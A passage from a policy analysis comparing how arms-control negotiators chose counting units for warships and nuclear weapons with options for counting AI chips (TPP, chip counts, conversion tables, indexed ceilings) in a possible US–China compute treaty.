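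The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. Researchers can partly check this by running the same comparison on two years before the rule, when the effect should be zero. The rule must also not affect the comparison group indirectly. If Chinese customers moved to data centres in the United States, where the remote-access rule does not apply, operators there would grow faster, and a comparison with them would exaggerate the rule's effect on total capacity. Stockpiling before a rule also exaggerates its effect, because it shifts purchases from the year after the rule to the year before.

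A 20-point effect could come from a strict limit in any unit. To isolate the effect of the unit, the analyst should compare affected parties that have the same capability but different chips. For the remote-access rule, the analyst could compare operators that rented out the same 8-bit capacity to Chinese customers before November 2026, some with H200s and others with B300s. Because TPP counts the B300 more heavily, more of the B300 operators would have been over the threshold. If the B300 operators then cut their Chinese business by more than the H200 operators did, and the two groups were otherwise the same, the unit would explain the gap.

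### Unequal effect and intent

None of these tests can show why a regulator chose a unit. The American TPP formula burdens B300 owners more than other owners with the same 8-bit speed. But BIS adopted the formula in October 2023, and Nvidia first shipped the B300 in 2025, so BIS probably did not choose it to burden B300 owners.

Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as drafts, official statements and rejected alternatives. It would be suspicious if officials had seen calculations of who would lose under each unit and then picked the one that hurt a rival most, even though another would have served the stated purpose equally well. It would also be suspicious if they changed units whenever the rival's hardware improved, though such changes can have an innocent explanation. BIS, for example, tightened its measures after makers designed chips to avoid them.

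American chip controls are openly meant to restrict China, so a heavier burden on Chinese companies shows that they work as planned. A difference in burden between AMD and Nvidia, or between Indian and Polish buyers, would need a separate justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

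## How arms-control negotiators settled on counting rules

Governments argued over what unit to count long before AI, first for warships and later for nuclear missiles. Each government tended to prefer the unit that counted its rival's strengths and left out its own. Officials devised formulas several times to combine all the relevant factors, but the treaties they signed mostly paired a simple count with separate ceilings on the weapons that worried one side most.

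### Standard displacement in the Washington Treaty

After the First World War, American naval officers wanted a fleet equal to Britain's and at least one and two-thirds times the size of Japan's. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, describes how Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked for a "yardstick" to measure fleets before the Washington conference of 1921–22. The resulting treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for Britain, the United States and Japan. The American ceiling was 525,000 tons, with no new ship above 35,000, according to a navy data book on the website Shipscribe.

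A ship's tonnage depends on what it is carrying. The US Navy's "normal displacement" included two-thirds of a full load of fuel and stores, according to another navy book on Shipscribe. The treaty's "standard displacement" counted a ship with its full crew, weapons and stores but no fuel.

Leaving out fuel favoured navies that had to sail far from their bases. The United States had few bases in the Pacific, while Britain had bases around the world. *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989) reports that the General Board, the navy's advisory panel of senior officers, wanted battleships that could sail more than 10,000 nautical miles without refuelling. If an American battleship needed 5,000 tons of fuel and a British one 2,000, the treaty would still have allowed each ship 35,000 tons of hull, armour, guns and stores. A limit that included fuel would have left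 the American ship 30,000 tons for these and the British ship 33,000.

The new measure did not apply to completed ships, which kept their existing tonnage ratings, as Hansard (1929), the record of the British Parliament, shows. Britain had rated its ships in "legend" tons, based on their design weight. In 1927 it revealed that its capital ships came to about 604,000 standard tons, which according to Braisted put the real ratio closer to 6 to 5 to 3. The member of Parliament who raised the matter in 1929, however, assumed that the standard method would lower the tonnage of old ships, since it leaves out fuel. The method could lower the tonnage of some ships and raise that of others, because a design weight leaves out any armour and equipment that a navy adds later.

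The treaty limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns per ship, but it did not limit their number. In 1927 Time reported that this had produced a new type of "super-cruiser". By then the British Empire was building thirteen of these heavy cruisers, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had started two. An American naval constructor, Captain A. H. Van Keuren, later called the type "artificial" because its designers had sacrificed protection to fit in speed and big guns.

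The limit may not be entirely to blame. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1939) compared Britain's treaty cruisers, nicknamed "tin-clads", with its earlier Hawkins class and found little real difference between them. The older ships displaced about 9,800 tons and carried seven 7.5-inch guns, while the newer ones displaced about the same and carried eight 8-inch guns. The negotiators had probably set the limit to fit ships that already existed, as American officials seem to have done for AMD's MI325X chip.

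### The cruiser dispute of 1927

At the 1927 Geneva conference, the three largest naval powers tried to limit cruisers as a class. The Americans proposed capping total tonnage at 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Each navy could divide its tonnage as it liked. The US Navy's General Board wanted heavy cruisers because they could cross the Pacific without bases and outgun converted merchant ships, which Britain could produce in far greater numbers.

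Britain had long shipping routes to patrol, so it needed many ships rather than large ones. It asked for 70 to 75 cruisers, or about 600,000 tons, and wanted a strict limit on those with 8-inch guns. The American proposal would have let Britain build thirty heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons each or forty light cruisers of 7,500 tons each. Under the British proposal, the United States could have matched Britain's total only by building many small ships that its officers did not want.

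The American delegates eventually accepted a ceiling of 400,000 tons, but the conference still failed. Congress responded with a building programme, and by February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, including 23 heavy cruisers.

### Reconstructing the cruiser yardstick

In April 1929, the American ambassador Hugh Gibson proposed on behalf of the new president, Herbert Hoover, that the two navies compare tonnage adjusted for each ship's fighting value instead of raw tonnage. A telegram from that year in U.S. State Department records uses a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard and adjusts other cruisers for displacement, age and guns. It leaves out speed and armour on the grounds that they depend on the other factors.

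Hoover's navy secretary asked Admiral Hilary Jones, a retired officer who had been a delegate at Geneva, for a formula. In June Jones proposed

E = D × A × G

where E is the ship's fighting value, D its displacement in tons, A a factor for age and G a factor for gun size. A new ship had an A of 1 and lost 0.02 a year, which left 0.60 after a cruiser's full life of twenty years. Braisted gives Jones's G as 1 for an 8-inch gun and 0.96 for a 6-inch gun.

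In August the General Board recommended a version without the gun factor:

E = D × A, with A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) ÷ K

where n is the ship's age in years and K comes from a table that the Board supplied. Braisted reports that the Board valued a twenty-year-old cruiser at 50% of a new one, which implies a K of 972 for cruisers. With that value, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Cruiser | Tons | Value by Jones's formula | Value by the Board's formula |
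|---|---|---|---|
| New, 8-inch guns | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| New, 6-inch guns | 7,000 | 6,720 | 7,000 |
| American Omaha class, 6-inch guns, taken as 5 years old | 7,500 | 6,480 | 7,220 |
| Small ship, 6-inch guns, 12 years old | 4,200 | 3,060 | 3,380 |
| The same ship after 20 years | 4,200 | 2,420 | 2,100 |

The Board's formula discounts ships less than the other does until they are about fifteen years old, and more after that. Both formulas favoured Britain because they counted its older ships at a discount, while most of the American fleet had yet to be built and would count at full value.

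The gun factor, G, was even easier to dispute. Admiral William Pratt, whom Hoover later chose as his chief naval adviser, pointed out that a 6-inch gun fired nine shots a minute and an 8-inch gun three. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its width, so a 6-inch shell weighs about 42% as much as an 8-inch one. G for a 6-inch gun should therefore be about 0.42 if it measures the weight of a single shell, but about 1.27 if it measures the weight fired per minute. Jones chose 0.96 because he thought the two guns about equally effective at normal battle ranges. Rear Admiral J. M. Reeves, a member of the General Board, considered the 8-inch gun's longer range decisive.

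The Board itself disliked the idea of a yardstick. It preferred tonnage limits for each category of ship and argued that the age and gun factors depended on subjective values. The Americans also kept their values secret from the British, so the two governments were discussing a yardstick without a common set of weights.

By September, Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald had reduced the British demand to fifty cruisers with a total of 339,000 tons. At a White House meeting on 11 September, Hoover had the Board's secretary calculate which American fleet would equal them. The secretary arrived at 21 heavy cruisers, the ten existing Omahas and five new 6-inch cruisers, or about 315,000 tons. Applying the gun factor reduced the five new cruisers to 4.5, because discounting 6-inch guns took more off the British total than off the American one.

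Hoover believed the admirals had accepted these figures as parity, but later that day they said they had confirmed only the arithmetic. After hours of argument, the Board agreed to a fleet with 21 heavy cruisers and five new light ones, still three more heavy cruisers than Britain would allow.

### The London treaty of 1930

By November, Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, was describing the remaining gap as 30,000 tons of cruisers out of 2.4 million tons in total, according to the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929). Those 30,000 tons were three heavy cruisers, and Japan also had an interest in them. MacDonald feared that if the United States had 23 heavy cruisers, Japan would claim sixteen, one more than Britain's fifteen. With eighteen American ships, the Japanese claim would fall to thirteen. Price attributes these figures to the old ratio of 5 to 3, but that ratio would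 give Japan only fourteen and eleven. The figures fit the ratio of 10 to 7 that Japan was seeking.

At the London conference in early 1930, Secretary of State Henry Stimson spoke of the yardstick's "futility", and Jones replied that he had meant it only for particular programmes at a particular time. The treaty dropped the formula and put heavy and light cruisers in separate categories, divided by gun size:

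| | Heavy cruisers | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| Britain | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 | 208,850 |

Part of the yardstick survived in a provision that let the United States replace any of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers each. If it replaced all three, its cruiser total would rise to 339,000 tons, exactly Britain's. The exchange rate implies a gun factor of 0.66, far below Jones's 0.96. Negotiators seem to have chosen the rate to make the totals equal rather than to reflect any estimate of what the guns could do.

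The United States went on to build all eighteen heavy cruisers. The light category allowed guns of up to 6.1 inches but did not limit how many a ship could carry. Japan therefore designed the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and later replaced them with 8-inch ones. The United States answered with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns on about 10,000 tons. Both classes had a heavy cruiser's size and much of its power but counted as light cruisers.

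Every member of the General Board testified against the treaty in the Senate, which approved it anyway. Braisted argues that the treaty served the United States well because it slowed Japanese construction when Japan was ahead in completed cruisers.

### SALT I: counting launchers

Nuclear negotiators began with an even simpler unit, the launcher. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) counted silos for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and tubes for missiles on submarines. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* gives the American limits as 1,054 ICBMs and 710 submarine missiles and the Soviet limits as 1,618 and 950, so the Soviet Union could have 46% more launchers.

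The United States accepted this because the agreement did not count American advantages. The United States had more long-range bombers and more accurate missiles, and it was fitting missiles with multiple warheads that could each hit a separate target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The agreement counted a missile with ten warheads the same as a missile with one.

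But the Soviet Union could add MIRVs too, and its missiles had room for more of them because they had much more throw-weight. A missile's throw-weight is the weight of its warheads, the equipment that releases and aims them, and any decoys. American critics of the launcher count therefore wanted throw-weight counted too. The Harvard professor Paul Doty joked in Time that American hawks argued in terms of throw-weight and doves in terms of warheads.

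The figures for spring 1986, from Warner, Kent and DeValk (1985), in *Key Issues for the Strategic Offensive Force Reduction Portion*, a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, show why:

| Unit | United States | Soviet Union | US as % of Soviet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | 1,665 | 2,340 | 71% |
| Launchers and bombers | 1,928 | 2,520 | 77% |
| Missile warheads | 7,877 | 9,218 | 85% |
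| Missile warheads and bomber weapons | 11,157 | 9,878 | 113% |
| Missile throw-weight (million kg) | 1.9 | 5.4 | 35% |

If an equal ceiling had been set midway between the two countries' totals of warheads and bomber weapons, the United States would have had to cut about 6% of its weapons and the Soviet Union none. Setting the ceiling midway between their throw-weights instead would have required the Soviet Union to cut its throw-weight by 32% and allowed the United States to almost double its own.

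Counting launchers had also done little to limit warheads. By 1986, the average American missile carried 4.7 warheads and the average Soviet one 3.9. Both sides had put more warheads on each missile they were allowed, just as Japanese car makers under an export quota had put more into each car.

### The case for and against throw-weight

The dispute over throw-weight also divided the American government. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, describes a breakfast in August 1974 at which Secretary of State Henry Kissinger suggested letting the Soviet Union have more launchers in return for an American lead in launchers with MIRVs. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger rejected the idea, arguing that a lead in MIRVs meant little if the missiles lacked accuracy and throw-weight. Poseidon, the newest American submarine missile, carried many warheads, but he thought them too weak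 and inaccurate to destroy a Soviet silo.

Schlesinger feared that a few hundred large Soviet missiles with accurate MIRVs could destroy most of America's land-based Minuteman missiles in a surprise attack. The president would then have few accurate weapons left to strike Soviet silos, and attacking Soviet cities would invite retaliation against American ones. Unlike equal numbers of launchers, a throw-weight limit would reduce this danger directly.

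Others in the government doubted the premise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought in 1972 that a successful strike on Minuteman was extremely unlikely, and the Air Force called the danger overdrawn. The White House national security staff pointed out that American submarines could still retaliate. Some defence officials themselves recognised that throw-weight could become a poor measure. A more accurate missile needs a smaller explosion to destroy a silo, so lifting power would matter less as guidance improved.

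Kissinger's main objection to equal throw-weight was that the Soviet Union would not agree to equality at the American level. Warner and colleagues reached a similar view a decade later. Since the United States had no plans to build much larger missiles, equal throw-weight would have required very large cuts by the Soviet Union alone.

RAND analysts therefore proposed a composite unit, the "strategic weapon station". A missile with MIRVs counted as the larger of two numbers, the most warheads tested on that type or its throw-weight in kilograms divided by 400. The Soviet SS-18, with ten warheads and a throw-weight of 7,600 kg, counted as 19 (7,600 ÷ 400). Poseidon, with up to fourteen warheads and 1,500 kg, counted as 14. Another proposal divided throw-weight by 500 and added the result to the number of warheads, which gave 25 for the SS-18 and 17 for Poseidon.

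The composite roughly halved the apparent gap. Warner and colleagues expressed the Soviet lead in missiles as equivalent to 460 American bombers with cruise missiles when measured by throw-weight, but only 220 when measured by weapon stations. They hoped this would make a compromise easier, but many officials in Washington considered the method too complex, and it went no further than the yardstick had.

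### Vladivostok and SALT II

In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met in Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. Two years earlier, American officials had put the Soviet total at about 2,500 and the American total at 2,200, so the ceiling was close to what both sides already had. Bombers now counted toward the total, which helped the Soviet Union. In return, it dropped its demand to count American aircraft and missiles based near its borders. The agreement did not limit total throw-weight.

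SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, kept these numbers and added ceilings inside them. The treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets out the structure:

- 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981
- within that, 1,320 missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles
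- within that, 1,200 missiles with MIRVs
- within that, 820 ICBMs with MIRVs

The innermost ceiling covered the weapons that worried Schlesinger, but it was set in launchers rather than kilograms. Throw-weight was limited only for individual missiles. Neither side could build an ICBM heavier than the heaviest either side already had.

The treaty also limited how many weapons each launcher could carry. Existing ICBM types could carry no more warheads than they had in past tests, and a new type could carry at most ten. Submarine missiles could carry at most fourteen warheads, and bombers at most an average of 28 cruise missiles. These limits were so loose that, in theory, 820 ICBMs with ten warheads each and 380 submarine missiles with fourteen each could carry 13,520 warheads, almost 50% more than all Soviet missiles carried in 1986.

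Satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads a missile held. Under SALT II, therefore, if either side had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted as having them, even if some held missiles with a single warhead. This overcounted the MIRV launchers of any side that put MIRVs on only some missiles of a type, but nobody had to look inside the missiles.

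The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments mostly kept to its limits until 1986 and built close to the ceilings. That spring, the United States had 1,198 missiles with MIRVs, two below the limit of 1,200, and the Soviet Union had 818 ICBMs with MIRVs, two below the limit of 820. The Soviet total of 2,520 launchers and bombers was still above the overall ceiling because the treaty's cuts never became binding.

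### START I: fixed numbers for missiles and a discount for bombers

In the autumn of 1985, both superpowers offered to limit their arsenals to about 6,000 weapons, but they counted different weapons. The Soviet figure included bombs on aircraft, and initially also American missiles and fighter-bombers in Europe and Asia. The American figure consisted of 4,500 missile warheads and 1,500 cruise missiles, and excluded bombs and short-range missiles on bombers. Warner and colleagues estimated that the excluded weapons would add 2,200, for a real total of 8,200.

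START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 counted warheads, of which missiles could carry 4,900. It counted each missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads. It also capped total throw-weight, the unit critics of SALT I had wanted nineteen years earlier, at 3.6 million kg. That was a third below the Soviet figure for 1986 and nearly twice the American one, so the cap constrained only the Soviet Union.

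The treaty counted most launchers as full whether or not they held a missile. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives examples. Emptied U.S. silos for the retired Peacekeeper missile still counted, as did 96 launch tubes on four submarines that the navy had converted to other uses and that could no longer hold ballistic missiles.

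The treaty undercounted the weapons that bombers could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, for up to 150 such aircraft, although it could carry up to twenty. A Soviet one counted as eight and could carry up to sixteen. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one. The SS-18, a large Soviet missile, counted as ten warheads, the same as an American cruise-missile bomber. Warner and colleagues had recommended this one-for-one rate between the missile and the bomber.

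### New START and the gap between counted and deliverable weapons

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which ran until February 2026, reversed part of this approach. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, including empty or idle ones. Inspectors could now check how many warheads a missile actually carried, so the treaty counted those, but it counted each heavy bomber as a single warhead.

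The bomber forces of 1986 show how much each rule leaves out. The United States had 98 bombers with cruise missiles, each assumed to carry twenty weapons, and 165 others, each assumed to carry eight, for a total of 3,280 weapons. The Soviet Union had 40 bombers with cruise missiles and 140 without, and Warner and colleagues put their total load at 660 weapons.

| Rule | American bomber weapons | Soviet bomber weapons |
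|---|---|---|
| Estimated load | 3,280 | 660 |
| START I | 98 × 10 + 165 = 1,145 | 40 × 8 + 140 = 460 |
| New START | 263 | 180 |

START I's bomber rule would have left out 2,135 American weapons and 200 Soviet ones. New START's would have left out 3,017 and 480. The full American arsenal, including missile warheads, was 11,157 weapons, which would have counted as 9,022 under START I's rule and 8,140 under New START's.

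The gap remains large in a smaller force. Suppose a country under New START has 1,490 missile warheads and 60 bombers that can each carry twenty weapons. Its force counts as 1,550 warheads but could deliver 2,690, or 74% more. If the country gives up one missile warhead, it may add a bomber with twenty weapons, as long as it stays within the limits on missiles and bombers.

### Does discounting bombers make war less likely?

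The official argument for the discount is that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack on missile silos, so a rule that favors them encourages both sides to rely on them. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and its crew can turn around, while a ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour or less and cannot be recalled. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) cites the former American diplomat Steven Pifer, who says that this reasoning had shaped American policy for some 40 years.

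A second reason for discounting bombers is that their weapons can face air defences, which neither side had agreed to limit. For this reason, former defence secretary Harold Brown and the analyst Lynn Davis proposed counting each bomber weapon as half a missile warhead. Under their rule, the American bombers of 1986 would have counted as 1,640 missile warheads.

New START's figure of one warhead per bomber had a more practical origin. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector who looked inside would usually find none. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the United States wanted to count the weapons stored at bomber bases, but Russia refused. The two countries compromised on one, which is more than the bombers carry on an ordinary day but less than they could carry after a few days of loading.

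Some American conservatives objected in 2010 that the rule would let Russia deploy extra warheads. The Center replied that any advantage would go to the United States, which had more nuclear bombers.

Cameron argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that the United States used the idea of stability to shift the nuclear balance in its favour. START I cut the heavy Soviet missiles that Washington called destabilising but left advanced American weapons comparatively unrestricted. Soviet negotiators defined stability differently, and their definition would also have restricted accurate American missiles and missile defences.

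The argument about time still holds, because bombers are slower, but Cameron's criticism shows that American negotiators applied the principle selectively. If a weapon should count for more because it threatens the other side's silos, accurate American missiles should have counted for more too. The bomber discount promoted stability but also favoured the side with five times as many bomber weapons, and it is hard to tell which mattered more to the people who proposed it.

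### What carries over to chips

Neither the yardstick nor the weapon station became a treaty unit, even though experts on both sides knew the ships and missiles well. Composite scores for computing hardware, whose weights are just as open to dispute, would probably face the same resistance. Negotiators did better when they traded specific items, such as three heavy cruisers for 45,500 tons of light cruisers. Chip negotiators could make similar trades if a few models made up most of each side's stock.

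Classifying by type, as negotiators did with weapons, would also work for chips. An inspector who cannot check how an owner has configured a chip could count every chip of that model at the model's highest tested performance. Capacity that owners had permanently disabled would then still count against their limits, as empty silos did for the United States.

But ships and silos were much easier to find than chips. SALT II relied on satellites, which can see a data centre but not the chips inside it. Governments also owned all the weapons and could save money by having fewer. MacDonald's party had campaigned on naval limits partly to reduce spending. A company that gives up chips loses revenue, so it has more reason to resist a limit or look for gaps in it.

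The largest difference is that chips lose value much faster than cruisers did. Under Jones's formula, a cruiser lost 2% of its value each year, or 12% over the six years that the London treaty lasted. Nvidia's B300 followed the H100 by about three years and has 3.4 times its TPP. At that pace, a chip loses about a third of its value each year relative to the newest model, and more than 90% over six years.

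Arms-control rules fell behind even slow-changing weapons. *Strategic Arms Control Beyond New START* (Evans, 2021) describes how Russia developed weapons that New START's definitions did not automatically cover, and lists intercontinental torpedoes and cruise missiles among those a new treaty should include. It also notes that START I took more than seven years to negotiate. If chips kept improving at the rate they did between the H100 and the B300, the best chip at the end of talks that long would have about 17 times the TPP and about seven times the 8-bit speed of the best chip at the start.

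## Writing a counting rule that stays acceptable

A treaty on chips would need a way to revise the numbers it sets. It would also need a unit that inspectors can check, and the units that treat the parties most evenly tend to be harder to check. Inspectors can verify a number of chips by finding and identifying them. To verify total processing performance (TPP), they also need the tested speed of each chip model. To verify the number of operations performed, they need the owner's records or access to the owner's computers.

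### What inspectors can check, and who bears the cost

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that most chips would be easy to find, because about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk assumes, the remaining 1% is still 200,000. Together, these could perform 10^26 operations in about a week at 40% of their 8-bit peak. Many of them are presumably scattered among small owners, though, and Kokotajlo thinks a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones.

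Using TPP requires little more work at each site than counting chips. Once a laboratory has measured a chip model, its TPP is a constant, and inspectors only multiply it by the number of chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices among the things inspectors can examine. The burden falls mainly on chip makers, who would have to give samples to a laboratory that the other side trusts. Huawei would reveal more than Nvidia because it publishes less about its chips.

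Al Ramiah and colleagues consider memory and connection speeds too complex and variable for the main limit, so they would use them only for secondary checks. This is a good reason not to measure how a chip uses its memory, which changes from job to job, but a weaker reason to leave out rated memory bandwidth, which a laboratory can test as easily as arithmetic speed.

Operations are much harder to verify. According to the UN brief, it is possible now, or will be soon, to verify how a party divides its compute between training and inference. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years of serious effort. One of its schemes depends on special-purpose verification hardware, which the parties would first have to build and install. IFP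 recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on verification, so the method is not yet ready for routine use.

Other proposals rely more on people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them about their projects and examine the hardware. These inspections could start sooner, but the inspectors would see much more than the number they came to check.

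Kokotajlo estimates that verification would require a few billion dollars of hardware at first, then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. Losing secrets may hurt developers more than these expenses. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing compute, and recommend exempting small-scale computing and developing methods that protect privacy. A developer with better training methods than its rivals has more to lose when its training records are inspected. Counting operations therefore burdens the technical leader more, even if both sides are allowed the same number.

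Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that no such system removes the need for trust. Each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its holdings, the monitoring equipment, and the rules for classifying what inspectors find. It would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. The objection applies to every unit, but it is weakest for a chip count because there is little to classify.

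### A published conversion table

A conversion table is about as easy to inspect as a chip count and keeps most of the accuracy of TPP. Suppose parties A and B from the earlier examples are countries negotiating a treaty. A has 100,000 chips of 16,000 TPP each, and B has 200,000 chips of 6,000 TPP each. The table could give A's chip 8 points and B's chip 3, so that one point equals 2,000 TPP. Inspectors would count each country's chips and multiply by the points listed for that chip, which gives 800,000 points for A and 600,000 for B.

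New chips are difficult to count fairly. Suppose the treaty gives any unlisted model the highest value in the table, 8 points, until a laboratory tests it. If B introduces a chip of 9,000 TPP, it would count as 8 points instead of 4.5, while a chip of 54,000 TPP from A would count as 8 instead of 27. The default looks cautious, but it would favour the party with the best new chips.

A safer rule would bar parties from installing a new model until it has a value. But then either side could hold up the other's chips by disputing the test, so the rule needs a deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which the maker's claimed speed applies. The maker would have to give up chips to offset any later correction.

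### Three corrections applied to one treaty

Suppose instead that A and B begin with the earlier ceiling of 150,000 chips each, which takes a quarter of B's fleet and none of A's. The negotiators want to spread the loss more evenly and consider three changes:

- Two limits at once: 150,000 chips and 1.4 billion TPP for each party.
- A sub-limit by chip class: 160,000 chips each, of which at most 80,000 may exceed 10,000 TPP.
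- Unequal ceilings: 80,000 chips for A and 160,000 for B.

The table gives the immediate loss of TPP under each rule, followed by the most TPP, in billions, that each party could eventually hold. It assumes that A can buy either chip.

| Rule | A loses | B loses | A's maximum | B's maximum with its own chips | B's maximum if A sells to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 chips each | 0% | 25% | 2.40 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
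| Two limits | 12.5% | 25% | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Sub-limit | 20% | 20% | 1.76 | 0.96 | 1.76 |
| Unequal ceilings | 20% | 20% | 1.28 | 0.96 | 2.56 |

The second limit stops A from growing to 2.4 billion TPP, but B still loses a quarter of its processing performance, and A's lead over B grows from 33% before the treaty to 56%. B could avoid this loss by replacing 100,000 of its chips with 50,000 of A's, which would bring it to 1.4 billion TPP, more than it had at the start. Whether B can do this depends on A's export policy, which the treaty does not cover.

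With the sub-limit, both parties give up a fifth and the present ratio stays the same. B can upgrade only half of its allowance. The sub-limit gives a new advantage to whoever can design a chip just below the boundary, much as navies put light guns on large cruisers. If A fills the lower class with chips of 9,999 TPP instead of 6,000, its maximum rises from 1.76 to 2.08 billion, an 18% gain that B cannot match without equally good designers.

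Unequal ceilings are a simpler rule that produces the same immediate losses. But if B can buy A's chip, it needs to replace only 32,000 of its 160,000 chips to match A's total computing power, and replacing all of them would give it twice A's total. A would accept unequal ceilings only if it could keep its chips from B throughout the treaty. It would also have to explain to its own legislature why the other side may have twice as many chips. The sub-limit is more robust because it works tolerably well whether or not A sells to B.

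A discount for low-risk uses would help the party with the larger cloud business and spare useful services. Suppose chips that serve customers count at half their TPP, and that A uses 60% of its TPP this way and B uses 20%. A's 1.6 billion TPP would count as 1.12 billion and B's 1.2 billion as 1.08 billion, which removes most of the difference between them. However, A could switch 0.96 billion TPP to training by loading different software, and inspectors would need access to the running chips to notice. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits that restrict existing chips to inference. Limiting the discount to chips fitted with such a kit would make the discount much safer, if the kits work.

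### Revising the limit

Suppose that three years later A can buy chips of 54,000 TPP and B only chips of 9,000. Three kinds of limit that looked similar at the start now differ widely:

| Limit | A's maximum | B's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion TPP, fixed | 1.4 billion TPP (25,900 chips) | 1.4 billion TPP (155,600 chips) |
| 150,000 chips, fixed | 8.1 billion TPP | 1.35 billion TPP |
| The TPP of 87,500 of the best chips on sale | 4.7 billion TPP (87,500 chips) | 4.7 billion TPP (525,000 chips) |

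The fixed TPP limit keeps the parties equal, but it allows A fewer and fewer chips, so pressure to raise the limit will grow. The fixed chip limit lets A reach six times B's processing performance. The index, which starts at 1.4 billion TPP, gives both parties the same nominal allowance, but B would need six times as many chips as A to use all of it, along with the buildings and electricity to run them.

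American export policy has moved between these approaches. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the decision to let Nvidia sell H20s to China as a shift from "freeze-in-place" controls to a "sliding scale". A freeze holds the limit at one level of technology, while a sliding scale raises it as the best chips improve. Rhodium Group doubts that the new policy will work as intended, because Washington wants China to stay dependent on American technology but Beijing wants self-reliance.

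Indexing the ceiling automatically spares the parties from renegotiating it each year, but it gives control to whoever can move the index. If the ceiling follows the best chip on sale, Nvidia can raise it by launching a better one. If it follows the weaker party's best chip, that party can hold the ceiling down by delaying its next chip. An average over all the chips both sides installed in the previous year would be harder for either to manipulate, though the larger buyer would still influence it more.

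Scheduled review gives control of the counting rule to the reviewers and the people who appoint them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular meetings of an expert panel and point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the training threshold without full approval from Parliament. The United States and China have no shared body that could do this. A panel with equal numbers from each side could deadlock, and if a neutral chair broke the ties, that person would decide every disputed change.

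Reviewers also need evidence about what a given amount of compute can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose testing models for this. These tests are imprecise, so they would need a large safety margin, and they can miss unknown dangers, so they could not serve as the limit itself. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and adding some private tests so that companies cannot prepare for them. Whoever writes the private tests would have considerable influence over the limit.

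**Revision by consent** gives each party a veto, which most benefits the party that the old limit favours. A, for example, would have little reason to reopen the fixed chip limit. If the old limit continues when talks fail, the favoured party can wait. If the treaty lapses instead, the party that could expand fastest has more bargaining power.

Drafters could combine the three by letting a formula raise the limit automatically by up to 20% a year, with a review every two years and mutual consent required for any larger increase. Over three years, the formula would raise the limit by at most 73%, while the best chip in the example became 3.4 times as powerful. Neither side could block ordinary growth in the limit, and a single product launch could not by itself more than triple it.

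### Units and shares in the 2026 proposals

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is Plan A, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other could check that it was doing so.

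The summary by Rodriguez and Cox includes two kinds of limit but does not name a counting unit. In the 2030s, countries would hold economic growth to one doubling a year through "compute cap-and-trade", which fixes the total amount of computing power and lets parties buy and sell permits for it. As an earlier step, a government could require companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and development.

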